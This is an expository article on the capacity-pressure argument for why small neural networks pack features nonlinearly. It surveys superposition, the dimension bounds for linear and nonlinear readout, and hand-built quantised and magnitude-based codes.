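# Capacity pressure as an explanation for nonlinear feature compression in small neural networks

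## The argument that few dimensions force nonlinear packing

Capacity pressure is a proposed explanation for why some small neural networks store information in forms that simple linear methods cannot recover. Each layer of a neural network passes on a list of numbers, called the activation vector. The length of that list is the layer's width. This vector has to hold all the information about the input that later layers use, for example that a picture shows a dog's ear, that a sentence is a question, or that the third symbol of a sequence is "b". Researchers call such properties features. The simplest way to store a feature is to give it its own direction in the space of activation vectors. According to the capacity argument, a network with many features and few dimensions runs out of usable directions and packs the features some other way, while a wider network does not need to.

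### Features as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if every feature i has a fixed vector Wᵢ and the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input. A feature may be a complicated function of the input, but the map from feature values to the activation vector must be linear.

If there are no more features than dimensions, the feature vectors can all be at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. If there are more features than dimensions, some vectors must overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature.

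| Values of the three features | Activation vector | Three dot products | Negatives set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the two inactive features read −0.5 when they should read 0. This error is called interference, and it arises because the active feature's direction overlaps with theirs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) removes the error here by replacing negative numbers with zero. When two features are active, the same procedure returns half the correct values. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and leave the network in the same state as when none are active, so no method of reading the features could distinguish the two cases.

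Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. It also gets easier in higher dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Writing and reading are separate questions

In the first two rows of the table, the features can be read more accurately without changing how they are written. Subtracting the smallest of the three dot products from each of them and multiplying the results by two thirds gives the exact values whenever at least one feature is off and none is negative. Reading each feature with a single dot product can't match this. For any three reading vectors, some feature's reading will be wrong by at least a third in some case where only one feature is active, at value 1.

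*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines linear representation, which concerns how features are written into the activation vector, separately from linear accessibility, which concerns how they are read out. Features are linearly represented when the activation vector is a sum of representation vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's value zᵢ. They are linearly accessible when every feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation vector is within a small error ε of zᵢ. That dot product equals the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all features j, so ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ has to be close to 1, and the interference terms ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ for j ≠ i have to be small enough that their combined effect stays small.

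The representation vectors may therefore overlap. In one of their examples, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, yet both features can be read perfectly because each feature's probe is at right angles to the other feature's vector. Garg and colleagues fairly criticize the literature for often treating the two properties as equivalent, and they prove that linear reading needs considerably more dimensions than nonlinear reading when many features are active.

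Nonlinear compression is any packing of features that cannot be decoded with one dot product per feature. By this definition, even the triangle above needs a slightly nonlinear decoder, though it encodes its features linearly, so superposition and nonlinear compression are less distinct than they sound.

### Why expect directions at all

The best-known evidence that neural networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect this pattern.

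A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it responds more strongly the better the input matches its weights, and the degree of match appears as a length along one fixed direction. A layer therefore produces directions without any extra work. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature with its weights in a single step, while a nonlinearly stored feature would first need decoding. The network also needs fewer examples, because whatever it learns to do with a direction carries over to every input on which that direction appears, including unfamiliar combinations.

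These arguments are about convenience, and they leave open how far the pattern extends. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent "some or many" of their features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. In a later review of the post, Smith judged that it had hedged too much and should have called the strong view wrong. The reason was mainly philosophical and did not concern a shortage of dimensions. Smith argued that positing a feature that "understands" a concept only pushes the question of understanding back a step.

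A single solid counterexample can refute the strong form. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, because it covers only "some" features, and its defender can always reply that the counterexample is not one of them. They want every such claim to name the model, layer, feature and data. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (small models trained to read a feature from the activations) distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but the player's own stones from the opponent's with 99 percent.

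Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form. To show that the network relies on it, researchers must intervene by editing the activations and checking that the output changes as the proposed code implies.

### Three ways to depart from directions

The disputed structures differ considerably. Quantised packing rounds one value to coarse steps and fits a second value into the gaps, much as 7 and 3 can share the number 7.3. Here both writing and reading are nonlinear. Magnitude-based packing stores several items along the same directions at different scales, so the largest dominates until a reader subtracts it. In its idealised form, writing is an ordinary weighted sum and only reading is nonlinear. Curved features spread their values along a line or circle that spans several dimensions,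 so each feature occupies a fixed subspace rather than a single direction. Lee and colleagues give the example of the circle of weekdays that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

### The argument in four premises

The capacity argument in its present form comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, who found that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence into a single vector one token (symbol) at a time, told the positions of tokens apart by magnitude. Their explanation starts from a count. To keep 30 possible tokens at up to nine positions apart, a network needs a direction for every pairing of token and position. They put this at 300 directions (30 times nine is in fact 270) in a vector of 64 dimensions.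 A code that marks position by size gets by with 30. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The network must store more feature values than its width can keep apart by direction at a tolerable level of interference.
2. Some nonlinear code can hold the same values with fewer directions.
3. Training can find that code, and the rest of the network can read it.
4. A wider network has room for separate directions and so does not need the code.

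Having more directions than dimensions does not by itself establish the first premise, because this is normal in superposition. At most nine of the 270 token-and-position features can be active on any one sequence. The premise depends on whether interference among those nine is too large for the part of the network that actually reads them.

The second premise is the easiest to grant, since one real number can in principle hold a great many digits. However, Csordás and colleagues note that numerical precision limits how many items magnitude layers can hold, and that such layers suit a sequence recalled in forward or reverse order but not a memory whose items must be accessible in any order.

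Much of the doubt concerns the third premise, and Elhage and colleagues had raised that doubt two years earlier in an appendix. They agreed that a network could in theory compress more tightly than linear superposition allows. But it would have to decompress the information before computing with it, so nonlinear compression would mostly be useful for storing information across many layers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, might struggle to learn a matching compressor and decompressor that both approximate functions with sharp jumps. The two might also need so many neurons that saving dimensions would not be worthwhile.

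The fourth premise assumes that training leads a network to represent features as directions whenever they fit. Csordás and colleagues draw this conclusion from their wider networks, which they describe as preferring separate subspaces when there is "enough space". The assumption is only as strong as the three reasons for expecting directions.

Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that a network with few dimensions must pack features nonlinearly. It could also leave out the less important features or represent features with some interference. The premises do suggest that having few dimensions favors nonlinear packing, and how strongly depends on how much those alternatives would increase the loss.

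None of these researchers presses the argument very far. Csordás and colleagues observe that large language models handle a very large number of features in a comparatively small vector, and infer that a similar pressure "could be well motivated there as well". They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether magnitude layers are useful for more complex real-world tasks. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* allows that a network might resort to dense binary codes when it has to memorise large amounts of uniformly distributed data, but describes the known constructions as too contrived for training to produce. Lee and colleagues leave open why some features are linear and others are not. They discuss two candidate explanations, neither of which involves capacity. One is that networks favour information they can retrieve easily, and the other is that linear structure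 follows from how often things occur together in the training data.

### Width is not the same as load

In this argument, "small" has to mean small relative to the number of features the model represents. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example. In a world with 10 million features, a model of width 10,000 might represent only ten of them, which leaves ample room, or it might represent a million, which is a hundred for every dimension.

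Trained toy models also suggest that extra width does not relieve capacity pressure if the network uses it to learn more features. When Elhage and colleagues gave their networks far more features than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned, so the ratio of features to dimensions stayed the same.

Capacity pressure depends on the number of features active at once as well as on features per dimension. In those toy models, every feature is active with a fixed probability, so a network that stores twice as many features also has about twice as many active at once. If width and feature count both doubled but the number of active features stayed constant, the wider network's task would be easier, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows much faster than width.

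### What should be true if the argument is right

If capacity pressure causes nonlinear compression, networks trained on a fixed task should use linear codes above some width. This prediction is the easiest to test but the least informative, because a wider network has not only more storage space but also more parameters, more neurons available for decoding, and a different path through training.

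Lowering the load at a fixed width should also restore linear codes. One could test this by giving the 64-dimensional network fewer symbols or shorter sequences. If it still layered tokens by magnitude when it had ample room for separate directions, a shortage of dimensions could not be the reason.

If a large model has as many features per dimension as a small one, and the same share of them is active, it should pack features nonlinearly too. Everything the argument implies about large language models depends on this prediction. Elhage and colleagues suspected that scale favours superposition over nonlinear codes, though they called this "just intuition" and acknowledged that nonlinear compression might stay competitive.

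Finally, no other factor should explain the switch. The most obvious alternative explanation is how a network reads out its memory. The recurrent networks that stored tokens by magnitude used autoregressive feedback, in which each token they produced became their next input. This let them subtract an item once they had read it. A network of the same width without feedback can't subtract items this way, but it has equally few dimensions. If it nonetheless stored its tokens by direction, a shortage of dimensions could not by itself explain the magnitude code.

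## How many dimensions linear and nonlinear readout require

The first premise of the capacity argument is that a network has to store more feature values than it can keep apart by direction at its width. Whether a given width is too small depends on how the rest of the network reads the features. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to handle m possible features when at most k are active on any one input. They assume linear writing throughout and compare a reader that can use any procedure with one that can only take dot products.

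### Reading by optimisation

For an unrestricted readout, the number of dimensions required comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. Here the list holds the m feature values, and the weighted sums are the d coordinates of the activation vector. When d is less than m, infinitely many lists produce the same activation vector. But if we know that the true list has at most k nonzero entries, it may be the only such list that produces that vector.

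This works if no two sparse lists produce the same activation vector. The difference between two such lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, so every set of 2k feature vectors must be linearly independent. Random feature vectors very probably satisfy a somewhat stronger version of this condition once d is a large enough multiple of k log(m/k). Basis pursuit then recovers every feature value exactly by choosing, among all lists that produce the activation vector, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The guarantee is uniform in the sense used in *Topics in Compressed Sensing* (2009), meaning that the same feature vectors work for every sparse list.

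However, basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation vector, whereas a neural network layer applies fixed weights once.

### Reading with one dot product per feature

For linear accessibility, Garg and colleagues require every probe to be accurate to within ε on every input with at most k active features, where feature values lie between −1 and 1. They prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough.

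The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random feature vectors. Each vector consists of d random signs divided by √d, so it has length one. The dot product of two different vectors is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. The probability that its absolute value exceeds a small number μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of vectors, so once d is above 4 log m/μ², some choice of signs keeps every pair's dot product within μ of zero.

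The same vectors can serve as probes. Each probe's output is its own feature's value plus at most k interference terms, each smaller than μ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the total error below ε. This gives d ≈ 4k² log m/ε². The dimension grows with k² because doubling the number of active features halves the overlap allowed between each pair of vectors, which requires four times as many dimensions.

The lower bound is harder. One might try to show that if too many feature vectors share too few dimensions, some of them must overlap, and that this overlap ruins the readings. But Garg and colleagues construct a code in which all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction and linear reading still works. They add one large common vector to every representation vector and a different one, almost perpendicular to it, to every probe. What matters is the overlap between one feature's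 probe and another feature's representation vector, so the proof works with the m-by-m table of those dot products:

1. If the probes work, the diagonal entries of the table are close to 1. The table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most d, because all the vectors have d coordinates.
2. A 2003 theorem by Alon implies that an n-by-n table with ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than μ everywhere else has rank at least of order log n/(μ² log(1/μ)). Take μ = ε/k and n = m/(4k + 1). If d is below the claimed bound, every group of n features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
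3. Draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between any two features that interfere this much. Every group of n points contains a line. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can lack under this condition, then implies at least m²/(2n) − m/2 lines. On average that is 2k per feature, so some probe picks up more than ε/k from at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those 2k interference terms have the same sign (this is the pigeonhole step). Switch on exactly those k features and leave the probe's own feature off. The correct reading is 0, but the interference adds up to more than ε, so the probe fails.

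### The gap at five and twenty active features

The table gives the leading terms for a million possible features, using natural logarithms.

| Reader | Leading term | k = 5 | k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse optimisation, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 61 | 216 |
| Dot products, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 190 | 1,445 |
| Dot products, sufficient | k² log m | 345 | 5,526 |

These numbers omit constants, which differ between the rows and, for dot products, depend on ε, so they show how the requirements grow, not the actual widths needed. Going from five active features to twenty multiplies the first row by 3.5, the second by 7.6 and the third by 16. The ratio of the second row to the first is k/log k, which rises from 3.1 to 6.7.

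The constant factors can be large. In the random construction above, a tolerance of ε = 1/2 multiplies the values in the last row by 16, so five active features would take about 5,500 dimensions and twenty would take about 88,000.

In all three rows, the required number of dimensions depends only logarithmically on the number of possible features, but strongly on the number active at once.

### What a bias and an activation function add

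A neuron takes a dot product, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. The last two steps might bring a network closer to the first row of the table.

Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to each linear probe does little to reduce the number of dimensions needed. They consider binary features and require only that each probe's reading be above some threshold when its feature is on and not when it is off. This is easier than recovering the features' values, yet the same lower bound holds whenever k is below √m. A bias shifts all of a probe's readings equally, and an increasing activation function can't change their order. So if a neuron's output separates "on" from "off", the dot product alone does too.

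If a network packed its features so tightly that only sparse optimisation could separate them on every input, its next layer would misread some of them. The network would need to spend several layers on decoding to benefit from the tighter packing. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can in principle implement a form of iterative sparse decoding, but says it is unknown how far language models actually use such methods.

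The lower bound also assumes that every feature must be readable, which may be more than the next layer needs. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with d₂ neurons contains only d₂ probes. It therefore can't extract an exponential number of features one by one.

### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a very small example that seems to contradict the result about activation functions. It stores two binary features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. This writes the features linearly, in opposite directions.

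The ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as max(0, h) and f₂ as max(0, −h). These estimates are exact unless both features are on, in which case the features cancel and the decoder wrongly returns zero for each. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 89 percent at p = 0.1 and 99 percent at p = 0.01.

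The best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Half the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, and a linear function of h cannot separate the two contributions.

The ReLU helps a lot here, even though the theorem seems to imply that it shouldn't. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) distinguishes reconstructing feature values from detecting which features are on, and this distinction explains the apparent conflict. If at most one feature is on, h is above 1/2 exactly when f₁ is on, so a dot product with a threshold already detects f₁ perfectly. The ReLU makes the value more accurate by turning an unwanted −1 into 0. If both features can be on at once, detection fails with or without the ReLU, because h is the same when both are on as when both are off.

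The ReLU's advantage also depends on sparsity. Above p = 1/3, this decoder explains less of the variance than the best linear one.

The example counts against the capacity argument's inference that having too few dimensions leads a network to write features nonlinearly. A network with one dimension and two rare features can write both linearly, and an ordinary ReLU in the next layer can remove most of the interference.

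### Worst cases and typical cases

The quadratic bound is a worst-case result. It applies when each probe must be accurate for every combination of k active features, including the one that interferes with it most. Training usually minimises average error instead, so rare failures may add very little to the loss.

Borobia and colleagues use a lower bound on interference. If each probe is scaled to read its own feature at full strength, the average squared interference between pairs of features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) for m features in d dimensions, whatever the feature vectors and probes. For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1/4, which the triangle attains with its interference of one half. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/d, so a typical interference term is about 1/√d in size. If k such terms all have the same sign, they add up to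 about k/√d, and keeping this below ε takes about k²/ε² dimensions. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, leaving about √(k/d), and about k/ε² dimensions are enough.

Vompa proves a precise version of the second case. If the feature vectors are random and the set of active features is chosen independently of them, then without noise the largest reading error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when d is at least (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ). For a million features, a tolerance of 1/2 and a one percent chance of failure, about 760 dimensions are enough for five active features and 3,100 for twenty, compared with 5,500 and 88,000 for the worst-case construction. In simulations with up to 24 active features and 64 to 512 dimensions, the observed failure rates approached a closely related approximation as failures became rare.

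This considerably weakens the case for capacity pressure. With random directions, and if occasional errors are acceptable, a network needs a width roughly proportional to k even when it reads using only dot products. Sparse optimisation still recovers values exactly and works for every combination, but there is no longer a quadratic gap in required width to favour it.

However, trained networks may do worse than random directions. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets of feature vectors. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations down into features, and 16 were weight matrices from one language model. For each set, they calculated a number of active features at which there is certain to be a feature that no linear probe with a threshold can read correctly. For all 40 sets, this number was 4 to 40 lower than for equally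 many random vectors of the same dimension.

The unevenness may partly reflect the autoencoders rather than the models. But in one model with a matched control, autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy had nearly as little average interference as random vectors. This suggests that the unevenness comes from what the model learned. The calculation concerns the worst-placed feature, so it doesn't show that typical readings fail.

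### Bits and readable features

"Capacity" can also mean how much information a vector can hold, which is a separate limit. Shi and colleagues note that a finite number of dimensions limits stored information only if precision is also limited. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least Δ to be distinguishable, then d coordinates can hold at most d log₂(1 + 2R/Δ) bits.

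A vector with 64 coordinates and 16 bits of precision in each can hold 1,024 bits. Specifying which 40 of a million features are on takes about 638 bits, so the information fits. But Borobia and colleagues prove that if features are written linearly and there are at least two more features than dimensions, linear probes with thresholds can't reliably detect every feature once the number of features that are on exceeds half the number of dimensions. For 64 dimensions that limit is 32, so the next layer can't reliably read in one step which 40 features are on.

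The recurrent networks that stored tokens by magnitude were far from the first limit. A sequence of nine tokens, each chosen from 30 possibilities, contains about 44 bits, less than one bit for each of the networks' 64 dimensions. If a shortage of capacity explains what they learned, it must have been a shortage of readable directions.

Nonlinear codes such as quantised packing also exploit spare precision. Small and large networks usually have similar precision per coordinate, so a network doesn't need to be small to use these codes, though being small could increase the pressure to do so.

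### Would nonlinear writing save dimensions?

All the bounds from Garg and colleagues assume that features are written linearly. They show that nonlinear readout can work with fewer dimensions than linear readout. This supports only part of the capacity argument's second premise, that some nonlinear code holds the same values with fewer directions. The bounds don't show whether writing features nonlinearly would reduce the number of dimensions further.

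A nonlinear code can save a logarithmic factor in dimensions if the readout is unrestricted. Vompa describes a code that stores the k largest values and the index of the feature each belongs to. This takes about 2k numbers, or ten for five active features, however many possible features there are. But the code is fragile, because a small error in a stored index can point to an entirely different feature, whereas a small error in a linear code changes the recovered values only slightly. Vompa adds that these jumps make the code very hard, though not impossible, to learn by gradient descent.

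Garg and colleagues leave open whether nonlinear writing helps when the reader is linear. It can't help when features are binary and only one is active at a time, because any code is then a list of m vectors, and the minimum interference that Borobia and colleagues calculate applies to every such list. It can only make a difference when more than one feature is active or features take intermediate values.

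For combinations, a construction using polynomials can beat the linear lower bound in theory. Each feature i is given its own whole number tᵢ. A set of active features is represented by the product of (t − tⱼ)² over every active feature j, stored as a list of at most 2k + 1 coefficients. Feature i is read by evaluating this polynomial at tᵢ, which is a single dot product between the stored coefficients and the fixed vector (1, tᵢ, tᵢ², …). The result is zero if the feature is on and at least 1 if it is off. For example, if tᵢ = i and only feature 2 is on, the polynomial is t² − 4t + 4, and evaluating it for feature 5 gives 9.

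In this example, the writing is nonlinear and the reading is a dot product with a threshold. For that kind of reading, linear writing needs order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. But the example requires impractical precision. With a million features and five of them on, the readings range up to about 10⁶⁰, and the threshold must still separate 0 from 1, while ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers have only about seven significant digits. The example shows that nonlinear writing can help a linear reader in principle, but it is not evidence that a network would learn to do it.

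A linear map can also read features that were written nonlinearly for a reason unrelated to compression. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses classical results to show that if an input passes through enough random nonlinear functions, a linear map can recover the input's underlying variables to any desired accuracy, under mild conditions on those variables. The random functions don't need to be trained to represent the variables. So a successful linear probe on a very wide layer doesn't establish that the layer writes its features linearly. The result holds as width grows without limit, so it doesn't help a network that is short of dimensions.

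Idealised magnitude-based packing still writes features linearly. Dot products cannot read them out because the vectors for "b" in different positions are parallel, so no linear probe can return 1 for a smaller vector and 0 for a larger one.

Matching pursuit, a standard readout method in compressed sensing, suits this situation. It finds the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what remains. Subtraction works especially well when each active feature is much weaker than the one before, because the weaker features then barely interfere with reading the stronger ones. A network that can subtract therefore benefits from spreading its items over different magnitudes. This benefit comes from the readout method and would apply in a wide network as well as a narrow one.

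Vompa found some sign that subtraction also suits the activations of a language model, Qwen3-4B. Replacing one layer's activations with a reconstruction from a one-step sparse autoencoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. With a matching-pursuit autoencoder, the increase was 0.041. Another iterative method, which adjusts all the features jointly, did worse than the one-step version when given more steps, raising the loss by 0.132 after 16. Vompa attributes the difference to the language model's few extremely large activations, which are easiest to handle by removing them first. The comparison measures how well an outside decoder can reconstruct the layer, and Vompa didn't test whether the model's own later layers read it by subtraction.

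## Two hand-built nonlinear codes and what they cost

The capacity argument depends on a nonlinear code that saves dimensions and that a network could plausibly write and read. Researchers have built two such codes that are small enough to check by hand. One packs two numbers into one, and the other stores a sequence of tokens at progressively smaller magnitudes.

### Packing two numbers into one

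Elhage and colleagues give a simple example of quantised packing. It compresses two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and below 1, into one number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

Z is a whole number, and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. If Z = 10, x = 0.62 and y = 0.30, then Zx is 6.2, which rounds down to 6. Adding y gives 6.3, and dividing by 10 gives t = 0.63. The first decimal place of t holds a coarse version of x, and the places after it hold y.

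To decode t, the decoder multiplies it by 10 again, which gives 6.3. The fractional part, 0.3, is exactly y. The whole part, 6, shows only that x is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the best guess for x is 0.65, which is off by 0.03.

The decoder recovers y exactly. If x and y are independent and uniformly distributed, the error in x is spread evenly over a step of width 1/Z, so the mean squared error is 1/(12Z²). For Z = 3 this is 1/108, or about 0.009.

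Linear codes do worse. Storing x and always guessing 0.5 for y gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of y, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Storing the average of x and y and using it to estimate both leaves each estimate off by half their difference. The two squared errors sum to (x − y)²/2, which also averages 1/12. No other weighted sum with a linear readout improves on this, because x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Even with three steps, the ideal nonlinear code has one ninth of this error.

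### The cost in neurons

The ideal code rounds numbers, and rounding has jumps that a ReLU network can't compute exactly. The network has to replace each jump with a steep ramp, and any input that falls on a ramp comes out garbled.

With Z = 3 there are two jumps. If each ramp covers a tenth of the range of x, a fifth of all inputs fall on a ramp, where the "rounded" value is partway between two whole numbers and its fractional part gets mixed up with y. The mean squared error in y for these inputs is 1/6, which raises the total error from 0.009 to about 0.043. This is still half the error of the linear codes, although the decoder also needs ramps, which add some more error. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that the code beat linear compression with ramps as wide as 0.1 and Z as small as 3.

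The code needs an estimated 12 neurons per step, counting two for every line segment. By this count, it starts to beat linear compression at 36 neurons for writing and reading combined.

This estimate seems too high. A ramp takes two ReLU neurons, one to start the rise and one to stop it, so rounding with Z = 3 takes four. The decoder needs four more to recover the rounded value, which it can then subtract from Zt to get y. Two further neurons can carry y and t through unchanged, making ten. Z = 2 would need only six, and its ideal error of 0.021 is well below 0.083. The code does need extra neurons, but not enough to rule it out.

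Sparsity is a bigger problem. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that one dimension with dense features is "somewhat of a degenerate case" for superposition. Even in one dimension, the comparison changes if x and y are usually zero. Suppose each is nonzero with probability p, and uniformly distributed when it is. A network can then store x − y and read the two values with two ReLUs, as in the earlier opposite-directions example. This fails only when both values are nonzero, and the squared error, summed over both values, averages p²/3.

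Quantised packing has to round x whenever x is nonzero. With Z = 3, and a decoder that returns zero for the lowest step, its error is p/54. The linear code therefore does better once p is below 1/18. With Z = 10, the linear code does better only when p is below about 1/300.

Elhage and colleagues raised three doubts about nonlinear compression, and these figures weaken only the one about how many neurons it needs. The doubts about decompression and training remain. The sparse case supports their hunch that superposition scales better, but only for two features in one dimension.

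### Small errors in a packed number

The decoder multiplies any error in t by Z when it recovers y. With Z = 10, a shift in t from 0.63 to 0.61 changes y from 0.3 to 0.1 and does not affect the estimate of x. A shift from 0.63 to 0.59 corrupts both values, because 10t is then 5.9 and the decoder returns 0.55 for x and 0.9 for y.

More steps therefore help only if t has almost no noise. If every t is too high by 0.02, the total mean squared error for uniform inputs is about 0.15 with Z = 10, nearly twice the error from discarding one of the two numbers. With Z = 3 it is about 0.05, so the coarser code still has a lower error than the linear ones.

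### Storing a sequence at shrinking scales

Tokens are already discrete, so a network can store them at different scales without rounding anything first. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that does this. The model adds each token's vector to its memory in turn, at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The sequence "b, d, a" becomes b + 0.4d + 0.16a.

If the token vectors have length one and are at right angles, the model reads the sequence back as follows.

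| Memory | Dot products with b, d, a | Token read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b + 0.4d + 0.16a | 1, 0.4, 0.16 | b |
| 0.4d + 0.16a | 0, 0.4, 0.16 | d |
| 0.16a | 0, 0, 0.16 | a |

After each step, the model receives the token it just produced as its next input and subtracts that token's vector at the scale used to store it. This is essentially matching pursuit with the order and scales fixed in advance.

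The ratio has to be below 0.5 because tokens can repeat. In the worst case, all the later tokens are the same and their contributions add up in one direction. For a ratio r, the later scales add up to at most r/(1 − r), which is below 1 only if r is below 0.5. At a ratio of 0.4, they add up to 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, which never exceeds 0.67, so the first token still gives the largest dot product. At 0.6, the sequence "a, b, b, b" would give b a total of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, and the model would wrongly read b first.

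Csordás and colleagues fixed the ratio by hand and trained only the token vectors and the output layer. All five training runs reached perfect validation accuracy. This shows that the code works and that training can find suitable token vectors for it, but not that training would discover the shrinking scales, which the third premise of the capacity argument requires.

With only two tokens, represented by +1 and −1, the code needs just one dimension. The sequence "+, −, +" becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. This is positive, so the first token is "+". Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second is "−". Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is "+". With unlimited precision, one dimension could hold a sequence of any length.

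### Order and precision

The code allows recall only in a fixed order. The model can't read the third token directly, because the first two obscure it until the model has removed them.

Mistakes also carry over to later tokens. If the model reads c instead of b and subtracts c, b remains in memory at full strength and hides everything after it. A code with separate directions for each position avoids this problem because misreading one token doesn't affect the others.

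Precision limits the length of the sequence. The ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.00066, so an error of 0.001 in the wrong direction is enough to change it. Enlarging the whole vector doesn't help because, as Vompa points out, it magnifies the signal and the interference equally. Bringing the ninth token up to a scale of 1 would also bring the first up to about 1,526.

Rounding has a similar effect. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. If a coordinate already holds the first token at a scale of 1, adding the eighth at 0.0016 does not change its value. In 32-bit precision, the same coordinate could register roughly 18 tokens.

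But these limits apply to a single coordinate that all the tokens share. Csordás and colleagues report that their trained networks easily used magnitude codes in bfloat16, and they suggest that several redundant coordinates may act as an ensemble. They don't know how many items such a code can hold.

Precision is an even greater problem for "bit-extraction" constructions, which use ReLUs to pull individual binary digits out of a number. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* notes that these often need weights that are exponentially large or small in the input dimension, beyond what practical number formats can represent. Encoding nine tokens at a ratio of 0.4 requires much less precision.

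### In what sense the magnitude code is nonlinear

The magnitude code meets the definition of linear representation that Garg and colleagues use. If we define one feature for each pairing of a token and a position, with value 1 if that token is in that position and 0 otherwise, then the memory is exactly the sum of the fixed vectors for the features that are on. For example, the vector for "the second token is d" is 0.4d, and the vector for "the third token is d" is 0.16d.

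The code fails the separate requirement of linear accessibility. Two-token sequences made from a and d are enough to show this.

| Sequence | Memory | Is the second token d? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, a | 1.4a | No |
| a, d | a + 0.4d | Yes |
| d, a | d + 0.4a | No |
| d, d | 1.4d | Yes |

Suppose some probe vector gives a higher reading for every "yes" than for every "no". Let its dot product with a be w and its dot product with d be u. Ranking "a, d" above "d, a" requires w + 0.4u > u + 0.4w, so w > u. Ranking "d, d" above "a, a" requires u > w. These conditions contradict each other, so no such probe exists. Adding a bias or an increasing activation function doesn't help.

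By contrast, a probe in the direction of d can always detect whether the first token is d. The probe's output is at least 1 if it is and at most 0.67 otherwise, however many times d appears later, so a threshold between these values separates the two cases. If a and d are equally likely in each position, the best linear decoder explains 86 percent of the variance in the first token but only 14 percent in the second.

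By these definitions, the magnitude code is a linear representation that is not linearly accessible. This follows from the formulas, but Csordás and colleagues say the code "falls outside of the LRH" (the linear representation hypothesis). In their view, a linear representation gives each position its own subspace, so that one can read or change each position independently. Yet they also describe the map from the code's features back to the activation vector as "a simple weighted sum". Lee and colleagues agree with Csordás and colleagues and list the result as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis.

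Much of this disagreement is about what "linear" means. Csordás and colleagues are right if the word includes independent readout, but their toy model is not a counterexample if it concerns only how features are written. Shi and colleagues' term, "nonlinear superposition", fits the code better because it covers features that a linear map writes into overlapping directions but that only a nonlinear decoder can recover accurately.

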